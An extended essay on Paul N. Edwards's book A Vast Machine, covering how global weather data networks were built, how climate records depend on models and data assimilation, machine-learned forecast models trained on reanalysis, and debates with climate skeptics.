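# Paul N. Edwards's A Vast Machine: climate models and the making of global knowledge

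## What the book is about and how weather data became global

*A Vast Machine: Computer Models, Climate Data, and the Politics of Global Warming* is Paul N. Edwards's 2010 history of how scientists came to know the climate of the whole Earth. It runs mainly from the weather observers of the nineteenth century to the computer models of the 2000s. Its central claim is that all global climate data depend on models. Instruments differ, stations move and observers cover the planet unevenly, so scientists need some kind of model to produce any record of the whole Earth. Edwards is responding to the complaint that global warming exists only in models and that a sensible person should wait for real data. The book deals mainly with models of the atmosphere and the historical temperature record, and Edwards grants that the scientific consensus on warming also rests on many other lines of evidence.

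Edwards is a historian of computing with no training in meteorology. His first book, *The Closed World* (1996), was about computers in American Cold War strategy. In an essay for Rorotoko, a website where authors describe their own books, he traces his interest in climate to the 1980s controversy over "nuclear winter", the global cooling that smoke and dust from a nuclear war might cause. Scientists had predicted it by applying climate models to war, so the subject was close to his earlier work. He began serious work on the climate project at Stanford in 1994. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he joined the University of Michigan in 1999 and returned to Stanford as a fellow in 2017. He later became a lead author of the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which he discussed in Strelka Magazine's *Building Climate Knowledge Infrastructures*. He was a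 friendly outsider to climate science when he wrote *A Vast Machine*, and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider had tutored him for years. In an interview, Monea and Edwards's *An Archive for the Future* (2016), he said he had worried about becoming a captive of the scientists' point of view and was not sure he had entirely avoided it.

The title comes from an 1839 paper by the young John Ruskin, later famous as an art critic. "Remarks on the Present State of Meteorological Science" appeared in the *Transactions* of the Meteorological Society, a London body that had resumed activity in 1836 after years of dormancy, according to the Scholarly Societies Project's *Meteorological Society of London*. Ruskin wrote that a meteorologist working alone wants to calculate the currents of the world's atmosphere but knows only the direction of a breeze. He wanted the society to become the moving power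 of "a vast machine". He asked for "perfect systems of methodical and simultaneous observations" that would show the state of the air over every point on the globe, in a passage Edwards quotes in *Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism* (2006), an article that covers much of the same history as the book. The society stopped meeting in 1843, but the ambition lasted.

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a particular time and place. Climate, as Edwards puts it, is "the history of weather", its average over years, decades or centuries. A thermometer that reads half a degree too warm has little effect on tomorrow's forecast, but it matters a great deal when measuring the warming since 1900, which Edwards put at about 0.75°C when he wrote the book. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up jointly,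 assesses climate research for governments. It compares and weighs existing models and data in large periodic reports.

Edwards argues that everything people know about the global climate depends on three types of computer model. Simulation models calculate how the atmosphere behaves from physical laws, and scientists can run them with more carbon dioxide to see the effect. Reanalysis models also calculate the weather, but they constrain it with past observations to produce a uniform record of the whole atmosphere. Data models, his term for a large family of statistical methods, correct old readings for changes of instrument or site and allow for the gaps between stations.

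### Three kinds of friction

Someone has to collect a global record before anyone can model it. Edwards calls this work making global data, and he borrows the word "friction" from mechanics to describe its difficulty. In a machine, friction reduces the work that can be done with a given amount of energy. In *Friction* (2010), a keynote for historians of computing, he applied the idea to information. Data friction is the time, energy and attention people spend to collect, check, store, move and access data. In the book's history, this work also takes money and involves a good deal of quarrelling.

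The Réseau Mondial, or "worldwide network", shows how much time and work it could take to compile global weather data. The French meteorologist Léon Teisserenc de Bort proposed it in 1905 as a system to gather the world's weather by telegraph. His colleagues took on a far more modest project, collecting monthly and annual averages of pressure, temperature and rainfall from two land stations in each ten-degree square of latitude and longitude, an area about twice the size of France. This required only a few averages from some 500 stations, but most of the data travelled by post, observers used different methods, and staff had to chase and confirm reports from remote places. The figures for 1911, the first annual set, came out in 1917. Later volumes took up to thirteen years, and the series ended with the data for 1932.

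Computational friction is the time and effort that calculation takes. By early in the twentieth century physicists understood the atmosphere well enough, in principle, to compute its behaviour, but no one could do the sums by hand fast enough to be useful. Forecasters instead searched old weather maps for a day that resembled the present one, and predicted that the weather would develop as it had then. Electronic computers made the calculations fast enough, and in 1955 the US Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy began routine computer forecasts through a joint unit. Faster calculation then made the shortage of data worse, because the new models needed values on a regular three-dimensional grid over very large areas, and gaps in the data harmed their forecasts more than they had harmed a human forecaster's.

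The third kind is metadata friction, the difficulty of recording, or later recovering, information about where, how and with what instrument somebody took a reading. Edwards encountered it in libraries. Meteorological offices routinely throw away old operating manuals when new ones arrive, and even the library of the World Meteorological Organization in Geneva no longer had some of the organization's own publications. Researchers recovered older editions of one discarded series, Publication 47, which helped them reconstruct ships' weather records. A temperature in a ship's log may be too warm or too cold depending on how the crew measured it, and information about the method may have been lost with the old manuals.

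### From weather services to the World Weather Watch

The telegraph made large-scale weather maps possible in the 1850s, and by the end of the century most countries with telegraph networks had a national weather service. Each service struggled to make even its own observers use calibrated instruments and the same units, and it had no authority over its neighbours. This was a practical problem in Europe, where countries are small and storms cross them quickly. Agreement came a little sooner at sea, where ships adopted a standard weather log produced by a conference in Brussels in 1853. Edwards calls these logs the oldest continuous record that comes close to covering the globe.

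In 1873 weather services from Europe and the United States founded the International Meteorological Organization (IMO) to coordinate standards for measuring weather and exchanging the results. It was a private association of weather service directors with no powers over governments, and members variously adopted, adapted or ignored its standards. The Dutch meteorologist Christophorus Buys Ballot proposed an international fund to build observatories on islands and in other remote places, but the plan failed. The organization had no permanent secretariat until 1926, and the secretariat's yearly budget never exceeded $20,000. As late as 1945, a standard American handbook left out a survey of the world's weather codes because there were too many.

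Many of the directors liked having no official status. They thought of themselves as scientists first, and feared that official status would turn them into their governments' delegates and bring politics into their meetings. Aviation weakened their position. A 1919 convention on air navigation set up a separate intergovernmental commission with its own rules for exchanging weather data, and the participating governments recognized that commission and not the IMO. In 1929, just before the Depression, the IMO wrote to governments to ask for official standing, but most ignored the request. In 1935 it tried to gain that standing by stealth. It would send its invitations directly to governments and ask each to appoint its weather director as an official representative. A meeting in Berlin in 1939 considered a draft treaty, but then the war began.

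Thirty-one governments signed the World Meteorological Convention in 1947, and in 1951 the IMO became the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a specialized agency of the United Nations. Its formal powers were still modest. Members promised to "do their utmost" to carry out its decisions, but could refuse any of them by notifying the secretary-general and giving reasons. The Soviet Union kept taking observations every two hours, though most members preferred every three. Delegates argued over whether the regulations should use the word "shall" or "should", and in 1955 they settled on two sets. Members had to do their utmost to follow the "standard" practices, which covered what a minimal global data set needed, while the "recommended" practices were optional. Departures from the standard practices remained common for years.

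The WMO had a permanent place to negotiate, a growing budget and the ability to embarrass members who did not comply. It could also donate instruments and train staff, which may have mattered most, because weather services that accepted this help also adopted the WMO's standards.

The International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme on the Earth as a physical system, served as a trial run in 1957 and 1958. Its weather component had about 2,100 surface stations and 650 upper-air stations. Collecting and compiling the results took until 1961. The organizers distributed them on microcards, which are small photographic cards, and a full set cost about $6,000. The same data would have filled ten million punch cards weighing around thirty tons. Some delegates then wanted the WMO to keep collecting the world's data centrally, but the majority left publication to the national services.

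That reluctance faded as satellites arrived. In 1961 President Kennedy promised the UN General Assembly cooperative efforts in weather prediction, and the Assembly passed a supporting resolution that December. Planning for the World Weather Watch followed, and the system began operating in stages from 1967. It was meant to combine automatic observation, a worldwide telecommunication network and computer processing, and it standardized how readings got from instrument to forecast. Members had a practical reason to take part, because countries that contributed readings received global weather products that very few could have produced alone. When some European governments began considering selling their weather data in the 1990s, the WMO, under pressure from the United States, drew up a list of basic data that members must share free of charge. Edwards reports that most complied, with some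 resistance.

In the book, Edwards treats this sequence as an example of how large infrastructures commonly develop, from systems to networks to webs. A national weather service was a system under one management. The exchanges of the IMO period loosely joined such systems into networks. The World Weather Watch was a web, or internetwork, in which systems and networks under many different managements worked together as one. Railways and computer networks have grown in similar ways. In the Monea and Edwards interview, Edwards recalls describing such histories to the organization theorist Michael Cohen, who replied that infrastructures must be complex adaptive systems, in which a change to one part forces all the others to adjust. That is a fair explanation of why standards moved so slowly and why they were hard to abandon once they were built into machines.

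### Infrastructural globalism

Edwards drew an argument from this history in the 2006 article and used it again in the book, where he calls it infrastructural globalism. The argument starts with forecasters' need for other countries' readings, because weather crosses borders. Those readings are of little use unless countries measure in the same way. Weather services did not consistently follow voluntary standards, so they asked governments to back them. Governments agreed, and over the following decades they built instruments, communication links and software around the rules, until staying outside became too expensive for most. Cooperation had depended on goodwill, but it became what Edwards calls "quasi-obligatory". Measurements from this infrastructure also produced a picture of the atmosphere as one object, so people could now study "the global climate", argue over it and try to govern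 it.

The Cold War gave governments several reasons of their own to go along. Jet aircraft and missiles required information about high-altitude winds, and nuclear planners wanted to know where fallout would drift. In the 1950s the US Air Force's weather service became the largest in the world, with an average staff of 11,500. Satellite reconnaissance required clear skies and therefore good forecasts. Weather satellites also had a political use. The historian Walter McDougall has shown that Kennedy's talk of peaceful uses of space was partly a way to head off legal objections to spy satellites. Countries that benefited every day from weather satellites would be slower to object to spy satellites.

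The same rivalry left gaps in the network. Full membership of the WMO required recognition as a sovereign state, which shut out both the People's Republic of China and divided countries such as Germany. China shared no weather data before 1956. The Soviet Union hid the locations of some stations near its northern borders, and American analysts worked out their probable locations by testing which positions fitted several months of weather maps. But the Cuban and American weather services kept exchanging data throughout the missile crisis of 1962.

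Decolonization brought in the rest of the world. When Libya approached independence in 1951, most of its weather service's staff were foreigners, and the WMO feared that observations would be interrupted. About forty more states became independent after 1955. By 1972 the WMO and the UN's development programmes had spent some $55 million on meteorological aid, which paid for about 700 expert missions and 1,500 fellowships in around a hundred countries. The United States gave most of the WMO's own share, and the Soviet Union gave roughly half as much, nearly all of it in kind.

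This is a persuasive account of how standards spread, in large part because of the detail about donated equipment. The last step, from shared data to political agreement, is weaker. In 2006 Edwards wrote that political agreement on global warming had come about "precisely because" the weather data network had matured. The order of events fits this claim, but it is also most of the evidence he offers. In his own book he attributes the scientific consensus to many independent kinds of evidence, which gives reason to doubt "precisely". Accepting the findings also did not commit a government to much. His example is the administration of George W. Bush, which acknowledged human-caused warming but still declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limited emissions.

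In a 2022 University of Washington dissertation, *Science and the Structure of Social Experiment*, Justin Lawson objects to histories in which climate science was neutral until industry campaigns politicized it late in the twentieth century. Lawson points out that the network that produced the data grew up from the 1950s under the United Nations, which is a political organization. Edwards does not explain the network by technical need alone, and Lawson counts his 2006 article among the accounts "more attuned" to how science and politics mix. But Lawson wants closer attention to who paid and who made the appointments, and uses Charles David Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide as the case study. Edwards's own history traces the political ties back further. National weather services were arms of the state from the nineteenth century, and the IMO's directors spent decades arguing over how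 to keep governments at a distance while working for them. These political origins make it harder to defend the network as apolitical, though they do not make its thermometer readings wrong.

The book's American slant is more awkward for its argument. Edwards calls it his deepest regret that he did not write a fully international history. He says that Swedish, British, German, Japanese, Soviet and Russian work gets less space than it deserves, and that readers could overestimate the American role. Infrastructural globalism is meant to explain why states in general accepted common rules, but the book documents the donors' motives much better than the recipients'. The 2006 article gives glimpses of the recipients' side. Newly independent governments often saw a weather service as part of building a nation, and in Israel, WMO help added to the new state's standing. In 1971 a Cuban delegate accused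 the organization of hypocrisy for excluding socialist countries while American forces destroyed weather stations in Vietnam. These examples suggest that a history written from Hanoi or Nairobi would give less weight to technical need, though they don't refute Edwards.

### How durable the network is

Edwards has often used the historian Thomas Hughes's idea of "technological momentum", that a technical system becomes harder to deflect as it grows. *Paul Edwards on Infrastructure, Time, and Risk in Climate Science and Politics* (Inhabiting the Anthropocene, 2020) reports a lecture on the long commitments that infrastructures impose, in which he returned to the idea. But he faults Hughes for neglecting maintenance, which requires paying people every year. He told Monea that "a lot of grunt work by people who mostly aren't acknowledged" keeps infrastructures going.

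In "Knowledge Infrastructures Under Siege", a chapter in the 2019 collection *Data Politics*, Edwards argues that trust in climate knowledge comes from the routines and truces that let organizations share and maintain data. Outsiders began demanding audits of that work in the 1990s, and by the time the chapter came out, during Donald Trump's first term, the US government had joined the attack. Edwards accuses it of trying to eliminate key instruments, cut funding for analysis, rewrite the rules of peer review and hand the collection of Earth science data to private companies.

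Trump's second term, which began in January 2025, brought larger cuts. *Data under duress*, a Nature Climate Change editorial of 7 April 2025, listed the early damage. Officials had removed climate data and tools from many government websites, including data that farmers used. Cuts to money and staff at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and at NASA had stopped larger projects in climate modelling and forecasting, and had affected data collection for fisheries and disaster planning. Some climate records had already been interrupted. The best-known record at risk was Keeling's series of carbon dioxide measurements at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which goes back more than six decades and is the longest of its kind. Planned cuts threatened the measurements, but they had not stopped in April 2025. Scientists and legal groups had begun legal action to keep data accessible,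 and others were calling for open repositories to hold copies.

The editorial also reports that collaboration with Russian climate researchers broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, and that the missing data from Russian research stations left a gap in Arctic coverage. Cuba and the United States, by contrast, kept exchanging data through a worse crisis in 1962. The most likely explanation is that they were trading routine weather reports, which both needed for the next day's forecast, while much of the data climate scientists depend on, such as carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa, isn't needed for that.

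Edwards's argument about what a country loses by leaving explains why a small country stays in the World Weather Watch. It explains much less about a rich country that stops paying for instruments everyone else relies on, and the United States, which paid for much of the network's growth, is the hardest member to replace. Copies in a repository protect the readings already taken, and later researchers can often correct a wrong reading if they can find out how the observer took it, but they cannot go back and fill in missing observations.

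## Why climate data depend on models and models on data

Scientists can often estimate a missing reading from others taken nearby or a few hours earlier. This is part of what Edwards calls "making data global", which means turning patchy, inconsistent observations into one coherent record.

In her short 2024 book *Climate Science*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker describes the usual steps for processing surface temperature data. Scientists have about a billion readings since the late nineteenth century. They first throw out the obviously wrong ones. Then they look for and remove jumps and drifts not caused by the climate, such as those from a new thermometer, a station that moved, a town that grew up around a rural site, or a new kind of bucket for hauling up sea water. Climate scientists call this removal homogenization, and they leave most of it to computers because there are so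 many readings.

An example that is not from Edwards's book shows how such a correction works. A station averages 12.0°C before its staff move it and 11.4°C afterwards, while the average of its neighbours goes from 13.0 to 13.2°C. The station was 1.0 degree colder than its neighbours and is now 1.8 degrees colder. The analyst attributes the extra 0.8 degrees to the move and adds 0.8 to all the later readings. This brings the later average to 12.2°C, so the station shows a rise of 0.2 degrees instead of a fall of 0.6.

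This correction is a very simple data model. It assumes that nearby places warm and cool together, and that the neighbours had no problem of their own at the same time. If either assumption is false, the correction can make the record worse. Even if both are true, the corrected station shows exactly the same rise as its neighbours, so it adds no new information about how much the region warmed across the move.

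Next, analysts convert temperatures into anomalies, which are differences from the same place's average over a reference period, often thirty years. If a thermometer always reads one degree too warm, the anomaly is still correct, because the average is one degree too warm as well. Anomalies are also more alike over long distances than temperatures are. A mountain station is nearly always colder than the valley below it, but both usually have an unusually warm month at the same time. The analysts average the anomalies within boxes on a map, perhaps two degrees of latitude by two of longitude, so that a region with many stations does not get more weight than its area warrants. Finally, they combine the land boxes with the sea boxes.

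Some research groups leave boxes with no readings empty, and others estimate values for them from readings that may be hundreds of kilometres away. Leaving them empty also involves an assumption, because a global average that omits most of the Arctic in effect treats the Arctic as warming at the same rate as the rest of the world.

### Filling gaps with a forecast

Weather forecasters had to supply a value at every grid point before a computer model could start, because the model works out what will happen at each point from the values there and at the neighbouring points. McPherson (1980), in *Evolution and Present Status of Objective Analysis/Assimilation at NMC*, describes how the joint American forecasting unit produced these values when it began regular forecasts in April 1955. Analysts drew weather maps by hand, and staff then worked out a value for each grid point from the maps and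 punched it onto a card.

By October a computer was doing this job. For each grid point, the program fitted a smooth curved surface through at least six readings around it, weighting near and distant readings equally. This worked well over continents with plenty of weather balloons. Over the oceans, the program often had to extend the surface beyond the readings rather than between them, and the results were so poor that the unit abandoned the method in April 1958.

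The replacement method started with the forecast the computer had made twelve hours earlier for the present moment. The computer compared this forecast with the new readings and corrected it around each one, making smaller corrections further away. It went through the readings four times, using a smaller radius each time to pick up finer detail. Where there were no readings, it left the forecast unchanged.

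A forecast often fills a gap better than an average because it contains information from earlier observations. Suppose that balloons over Japan measured a storm yesterday that is now over a stretch of the Pacific with no observations. The long-term average for the date shows no storm, and an average of the nearest stations shows only the weather at those stations, but a reasonable forecast moves the storm out to sea. Simple interpolation may also produce values that don't fit the flow of the air around them, according to Bannister's *Milestones in Atmospheric Data Assimilation*.

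Data assimilation, the general form of this method, combines the forecast and the reading, giving more weight to the one with the smaller expected error. In another example that is not from the book, the forecast for a place is 10°C, with an expected error of 2°C, and a thermometer reads 13°C, with an expected error of 1°C. The squares of the errors are 4 and 1, so the weight on the reading is 4/(4+1) = 0.8. The estimate moves 0.8 of the way from the forecast to the reading, which gives 12.4°C. Its expected error is about 0.9°C, smaller than that of either source.

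In general, if a forecast F has expected error f, and a reading R has expected error r, then:

weight on the reading: w = f² / (f² + r²)

estimate = F + w(R − F)

error of the estimate = fr / √(f² + r²)

These formulas hold if the two errors are unrelated and neither source tends to be wrong in one direction. The second condition often fails. If the model always runs one degree too cold, the estimate in this example will be 0.2 degrees too cold on average, and the calculated error of 0.9 will not include this bias. At a place with no thermometer, the estimate will be one degree too cold.

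Real systems make this calculation for millions of values at once. Some instead search for the forecast that best fits all the readings within a window of several hours. Satellite data require a further step, because most satellite instruments measure radiation at the top of the atmosphere, while forecasters need temperature, pressure and humidity. It takes a model to convert the radiation measurements into these quantities. Edwards uses satellites as an example of how much data can depend on models.

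### Is a reanalysis an observation?

Weather services keep their daily estimates of the state of the atmosphere, but these are hard to use as a climate record because changes to the services' models can cause jumps unrelated to the weather. Reanalysis avoids these jumps by running one unchanging model over decades of old observations. It can also use observations that arrived too late for the original forecasts. The first major global reanalysis came from two American centres and covered 1957 to 1996. ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives hourly estimates going back to 1940.

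A reanalysis uses the same model throughout, but the observing network changes over time. Suppose that the place in the second illustration had no thermometer until 1960. The reanalysis would be 1 degree too cold before that year and only 0.2 degrees too cold afterwards, so it would show a warming of 0.8 degrees even if the climate never changed. Thorne and Vose (2010), in *Reanalyses Suitable for Characterizing Long-Term Trends*, proposed that the uncertainty of a "climate quality" reanalysis should be less than a tenth of the climate change that scientists expect over several decades. They took the expected change from climate models, so even this test of the data would depend on simulations.

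Many scientists call reanalysis data "observations", but others warn against it. Parker (2016), in *Reanalyses and Observations*, considers four possible differences. One is that scientists infer a reanalysis but simply read an instrument. She rejects this because ordinary measurements involve inference too. A rain gauge, for example, misses some rain in high wind, so scientists have to correct its readings with an equation. Another is that a reanalysis relies on forecasts. It does, but she thinks this matters only if the forecasts make the result less accurate. A third is that the readings alone are too few to settle the answer, so a reanalysis needs a first guess. She points out that filling in empty grid boxes in the standard temperature records poses a very similar problem.

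The difference she takes seriously is that scientists know less about the errors in a reanalysis than about those in an instrument reading. A manufacturer can check a thermometer against a reference standard and tell the buyer it is accurate to within, say, 0.15°C. Nobody has an accurate picture of the whole atmosphere to check a reanalysis against, and many reanalyses come with no error estimates.

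The Twentieth Century Reanalysis, which covers 1871 to 2011, is an exception because it does not use temperatures from land stations. In 2013 Compo and colleagues could therefore compare its land temperatures with station records. As Parker reports, the two agreed rather well, which is good evidence that the warming is not a product of badly sited thermometers. But the differences were somewhat larger than the stated errors could explain, which suggests that the error estimates were too small, particularly those of the reanalysis.

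In her 2024 book, Parker concludes that estimates of global warming from reanalysis are at least attempts at measurement, and that they could in principle succeed. This seems right, and it means that whether we call a reanalysis "observation" matters less than which quantity it estimates. A reanalysis should be good for surface temperature in a region full of thermometers. Rainfall is harder to forecast, so there is less reason to trust a reanalysis of it where readings are scarce.

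### Bokulich's seven ways

Edwards calls the mutual dependence of models and data "model-data symbiosis". The philosopher Alisa Bokulich, in *Towards a Taxonomy of the Model-Ladenness of Data*, finds the idea insightful but undeveloped. She also thinks that discussing it only in connection with climate could give the false impression that climate science is unusual in this respect. She lists seven ways data can depend on models and gives examples from other earth sciences.

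| Way | What it involves | Bokulich's example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Turning what an instrument detects into the quantity of interest | The travel time of a sound pulse into the depth of an oil reservoir |
| Correction | Subtracting unwanted influences | Removing the effects of latitude, height and nearby hills from gravity readings |
| Interpolation | Estimating values between measurements | Magnetic maps for finding iron ore |
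| Scaling | Moving from one scale to another | From small samples of sediment to a whole aquifer |
| Fusion | Combining different kinds of data | Volcanic ash, fossils and magnetic reversals in one geological timeline |
| Assimilation | Combining data with a model's running estimates | Ground movements and models of magma, to forecast eruptions |
| Synthetic data | Using simulated data to test the other methods | Simulated fossil records with known gaps |

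Bokulich argues that these methods usually make data more accurate. Her best example is gravity readings, which geologists can't use without correcting them. Geologists look for slight differences in gravity that reveal the density of the rock below, but the correction for latitude alone can be as large as 5,000 milligals (a milligal is a hundred-thousandth of a metre per second squared), and the corrections for nearby hills and valleys may be tens of milligals.

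It is less clear how far this argument goes. In her abstract she writes that model-filtered data are "typically" more accurate than raw data, but by the end of the paper she claims this only "in some instances". The seven categories, with their well-chosen examples, support the weaker claim. They can't show how often processing goes wrong, and she accepts that it can introduce new errors. She advises testing each method, for instance on synthetic data. For a temperature record, that would mean inventing station histories, adding false jumps, and checking whether the correction program finds them. A program that fails this test is unlikely to work on real stations, though it may pass and still not work on them.

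Kooiti Masuda, commenting on a review of the book on the blog ClimateSight, complained that Edwards uses "model" in several senses without saying so. That is a little unfair, since the introduction distinguishes three types. But his claim that "without models, there are no data" covers both adding 0.8 degrees to a station record and simulating a whole atmosphere, and these can go wrong in very different ways.

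### How observations get into simulation models

Simulation models also contain data, which is the other half of the symbiosis. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells, with a grid across the surface and layers above it. The computer works forward in short steps of simulated time, often ten or fifteen minutes. At each step it uses the laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between neighbouring cells. The next step starts from those results.

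Many important processes are too small for a model's grid to represent directly. In 1963 the cells of a pioneering model at the University of California, Los Angeles, were seven degrees by nine, roughly 800 by 1,000 kilometres at the equator. Later models have had much finer grids, but clouds can still be smaller than a cell. Modellers deal with this by parameterization, for example by writing a formula that increases a cell's cloud cover as its average humidity rises. In *History of climate modeling*, Edwards (2011) calls parameterization the most difficult part of climate modelling and a source of considerable scientific and political controversy.

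Physics rarely determines every number in such a formula, so modellers also need observations. Field measurements may narrow a number to a range. Modellers then tune the uncertain numbers by running the whole model, comparing the results with observations such as the amount of sunlight the Earth reflects, and adjusting the numbers to improve the match.

Modellers who adjust a model's clouds until the simulated Earth reflects the right amount of sunlight can't cite that match as evidence that the clouds are right. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) applies this rule to any observation used to tune a model. It adds that a closely tuned model may still predict better than a similar model tuned less closely.

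Tuning a model to one observation can also weaken other tests of it. Reflected sunlight affects temperature, so if a model has been tuned to match observed reflected sunlight, a match with the average global temperature is weaker evidence for the model, even if nobody tuned it to temperature directly. Simulating a very different climate from the distant past is a better test, and Edwards lists it among the methods modellers use.

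Modellers also try to reproduce the temperatures of the twentieth century, which they already know. In his 2011 article Edwards shows 58 simulations from 14 models that included both human and natural influences. Their average followed the observed temperatures reasonably well. In another 19 simulations, from five models with natural influences only, the average began to fall below the observed record around 1960 and had diverged from it completely by 1980. Tuning might have helped the first group match the record, but it explains the second group's failure much less well, because the sun and volcanoes provided little warming for tuned parameters to amplify.

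### Records that shimmer

Climate scientists repeatedly investigate how people took old readings and correct the readings for what they learn. Edwards calls this infrastructural inversion, a term he takes from Geoffrey Bowker. In an essay about the book, he argues that this process can never produce a perfect and final data set, because someone can always find more old records or improve the data models. He uses "shimmering" to describe how the record changes slightly with each revision but stays close to one trend.

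The idea of shimmering would be empty if it covered any change to a record. A good test, which Parker takes from the philosopher Eran Tal, is whether sufficiently different ways of measuring the same thing agree to within their stated errors. By this standard, a record would fail to converge if new versions kept moving the trend by more than the stated error, or if separate groups' trends stayed further apart than their errors allowed and nobody could find the reason.

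Global surface temperature does well on this test. Parker compares three records built with the standard steps against ERA5 and a record from the research group Berkeley Earth, which used many more stations and a different statistical method. The estimates usually fall within or close to one another's error ranges, and analyses consistently find that the last decade was about 1°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the groups share much of their thermometer data. The Twentieth Century Reanalysis is an especially useful check because it leaves out the land thermometers.

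Early satellite and balloon data conflicted with climate models, and the dispute reached a US congressional hearing. Bokulich quotes the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd's verdict that "the models were mostly right and the early data were mostly wrong". The case supports Edwards, but scientists may look harder for mistakes in data that contradict their models than in data that agree, and the records could then converge on the models' errors. The best protection is to require that every correction have a physical reason that others can check without using the climate model.

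### Forecasting models trained on reanalysis

Edwards wrote before weather services began using forecasting models that do not solve the equations of physics. ECMWF runs one, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model, the IFS. AIFS is a neural network, a program with very many adjustable values. In training, the computer repeatedly predicts the next state of the atmosphere from an earlier one and changes these values to reduce the error. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of such models during the South Asian monsoon, ECMWF first trained AIFS on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2018, then on analyses, which are estimates of the state of the atmosphere produced in its daily forecasting. AIFS also starts each day's forecast from an IFS analysis (*AIFS*, 2024).

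*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that, in the medium range, AIFS forecasts stay equally accurate for 12 to 24 hours longer than those of the physics-based IFS. The IFS is still better at some tasks. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares sets of 50 forecasts from each system for wind speed ten metres above the ground, and the IFS generally does better, perhaps partly because it uses a finer grid.

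ECMWF measured much of AIFS's advantage by comparing its forecasts with the IFS analysis, which had also supplied their starting values. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) uses ERA5 both to start the forecasts and to judge them. Tests like these measure how well a network predicts the next analysis, which isn't quite the same as the weather. If the analysis has a systematic error and the network has learned it, the test counts the error as skill. ECMWF's comparison with satellite observations of the sunlight reaching the ground is more reassuring, because AIFS was about a day ahead there too.

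*AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which forecasts several weeks ahead, shows more clearly what these networks take from physics-based models. An older version of the IFS produced ERA5 on a grid of about 31 kilometres, while the current version produces daily analyses at about 9 kilometres. A network trained on one product may do worse when it starts from the other. The developers therefore added recent analyses to the training data for the version meant for daily use, and trained a companion version on ERA5 alone. This sensitivity to the choice of analysis suggests that the networks learn features of the physics-based model as well as how the atmosphere behaves.

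Training AIFS on a reanalysis extends Edwards's argument, because a physics-based model helped produce the training data. But AIFS doesn't fit well into his three types of model. It predicts the weather like a simulation model, but learns its rules from data rather than physical theory. It also makes the symbiosis between models and data less useful as a check. In a physics-based model, a conflict between the equations and the observations can reveal an error in either, but a network trained on a reanalysis has no separate equations that could conflict with the reanalysis.

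The difference matters more for climate than for weather. A physics-based model can simulate a world with twice the pre-industrial carbon dioxide because the laws of motion and energy still apply there, even if some of the model's parameterizations do not. AIFS was trained on data from 1979 to 2018, when carbon dioxide never reached that level, so its skill at forecasting next week's weather is weak evidence that it could predict the climate of such a world.

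## The reply to climate skeptics and how reviewers judged it

In April 2009 the physicist Freeman Dyson told an interviewer that climate scientists overestimate their models. "They forget they are only models," he said. Edwards quotes the remark on the first page of his introduction as an example of the complaint he answers in the book.

### The case for waiting

This complaint has a reasonable version. Climate models simplify processes that matter, different models give different answers, and cutting emissions is expensive. Someone who accepts all this may want measured temperatures to settle the question before governments spend the money.

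A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives heard this argument in November 1995, as the American Institute of Physics reported in *Rohrabacher Challenges Implications of Global Warming* (1995). The Republican chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, asked whether anyone was certain enough to justify changing millions of lives at enormous cost. Peter Guerrero of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, agreed that poor knowledge of clouds and a lack of computing power limited the models, but he still thought warming was likely. Patrick Michaels of the University of Virginia, a skeptic, pointed out that estimates of future warming had come down over the years. None of the witnesses argued that the climate would not change.

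William Nierenberg of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography made the best argument for delay, and it did not require distrust of models. He had no doubt that carbon dioxide would affect the climate. But recent calculations suggested that it left the atmosphere sooner than he had believed, so emission cuts would work faster, and he concluded that "one can now safely wait". Jerry Mahlman of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration warned that there was "no soft landing spot", though he agreed that any theory must be checked against data.

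Some Republicans and their witnesses went further and demanded "sound science". *Political Science*, a newsletter article on the 1995 hearings, lists four meanings of the phrase found in an analysis of the transcripts. One ruled out science with any uncertainty in its conclusions, and another ruled out anything not strictly empirical, including models derived from observations. George Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, objected in a report that such a standard would exclude computer models altogether, and that regulators could then protect people's health only after something had damaged it. House Science Committee Democrats summarized his report in *Brown Releases Report on Fringe Science* (1996). Brown was taking a side in the dispute, but he was right that regulators would have to act too late. The same demand affected regulation outside climate policy. Neff and Goldman (2005), in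 *Regulatory Parallels to Daubert*, argue that pressure for ever more data and review delayed environmental and health standards.

The most developed recent version of the skeptics' case came from the US Energy Department in July 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had asked five researchers to review climate science, including evidence that challenges the mainstream view. In *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Christy, Curry and colleagues (2025) accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They object that several dozen climate models give anything from 1.8 to 5.7°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, a range they consider too wide to offer much guidance. They also argue that the models generally "run hot", with more warming in recent decades than instruments show, both at the surface and in the air above. Estimates they call "data-driven" are lower and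 fall in a narrower range. Their argument is better than Dyson's remark because they identify a test that they say the models have failed.

Many climate scientists reacted angrily. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist who worked on a 450-page response, writes that the team found selective quotation, omitted results and simple errors (Dessler (2026), *The Fix Is Still In*). Carbon Brief, a climate news site, consulted dozens of scientists and counted at least 100 false or misleading statements in the 140-page report. The timing also drew suspicion because the government was proposing to overturn the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the basis for its emission rules (Science Feedback, *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science*). Florida officials still cited the report in February 2026 to question the "so-called climate crisis" (Aton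 and Waldman (2026), *Florida DOGE embraces Trump's disputed climate report*).

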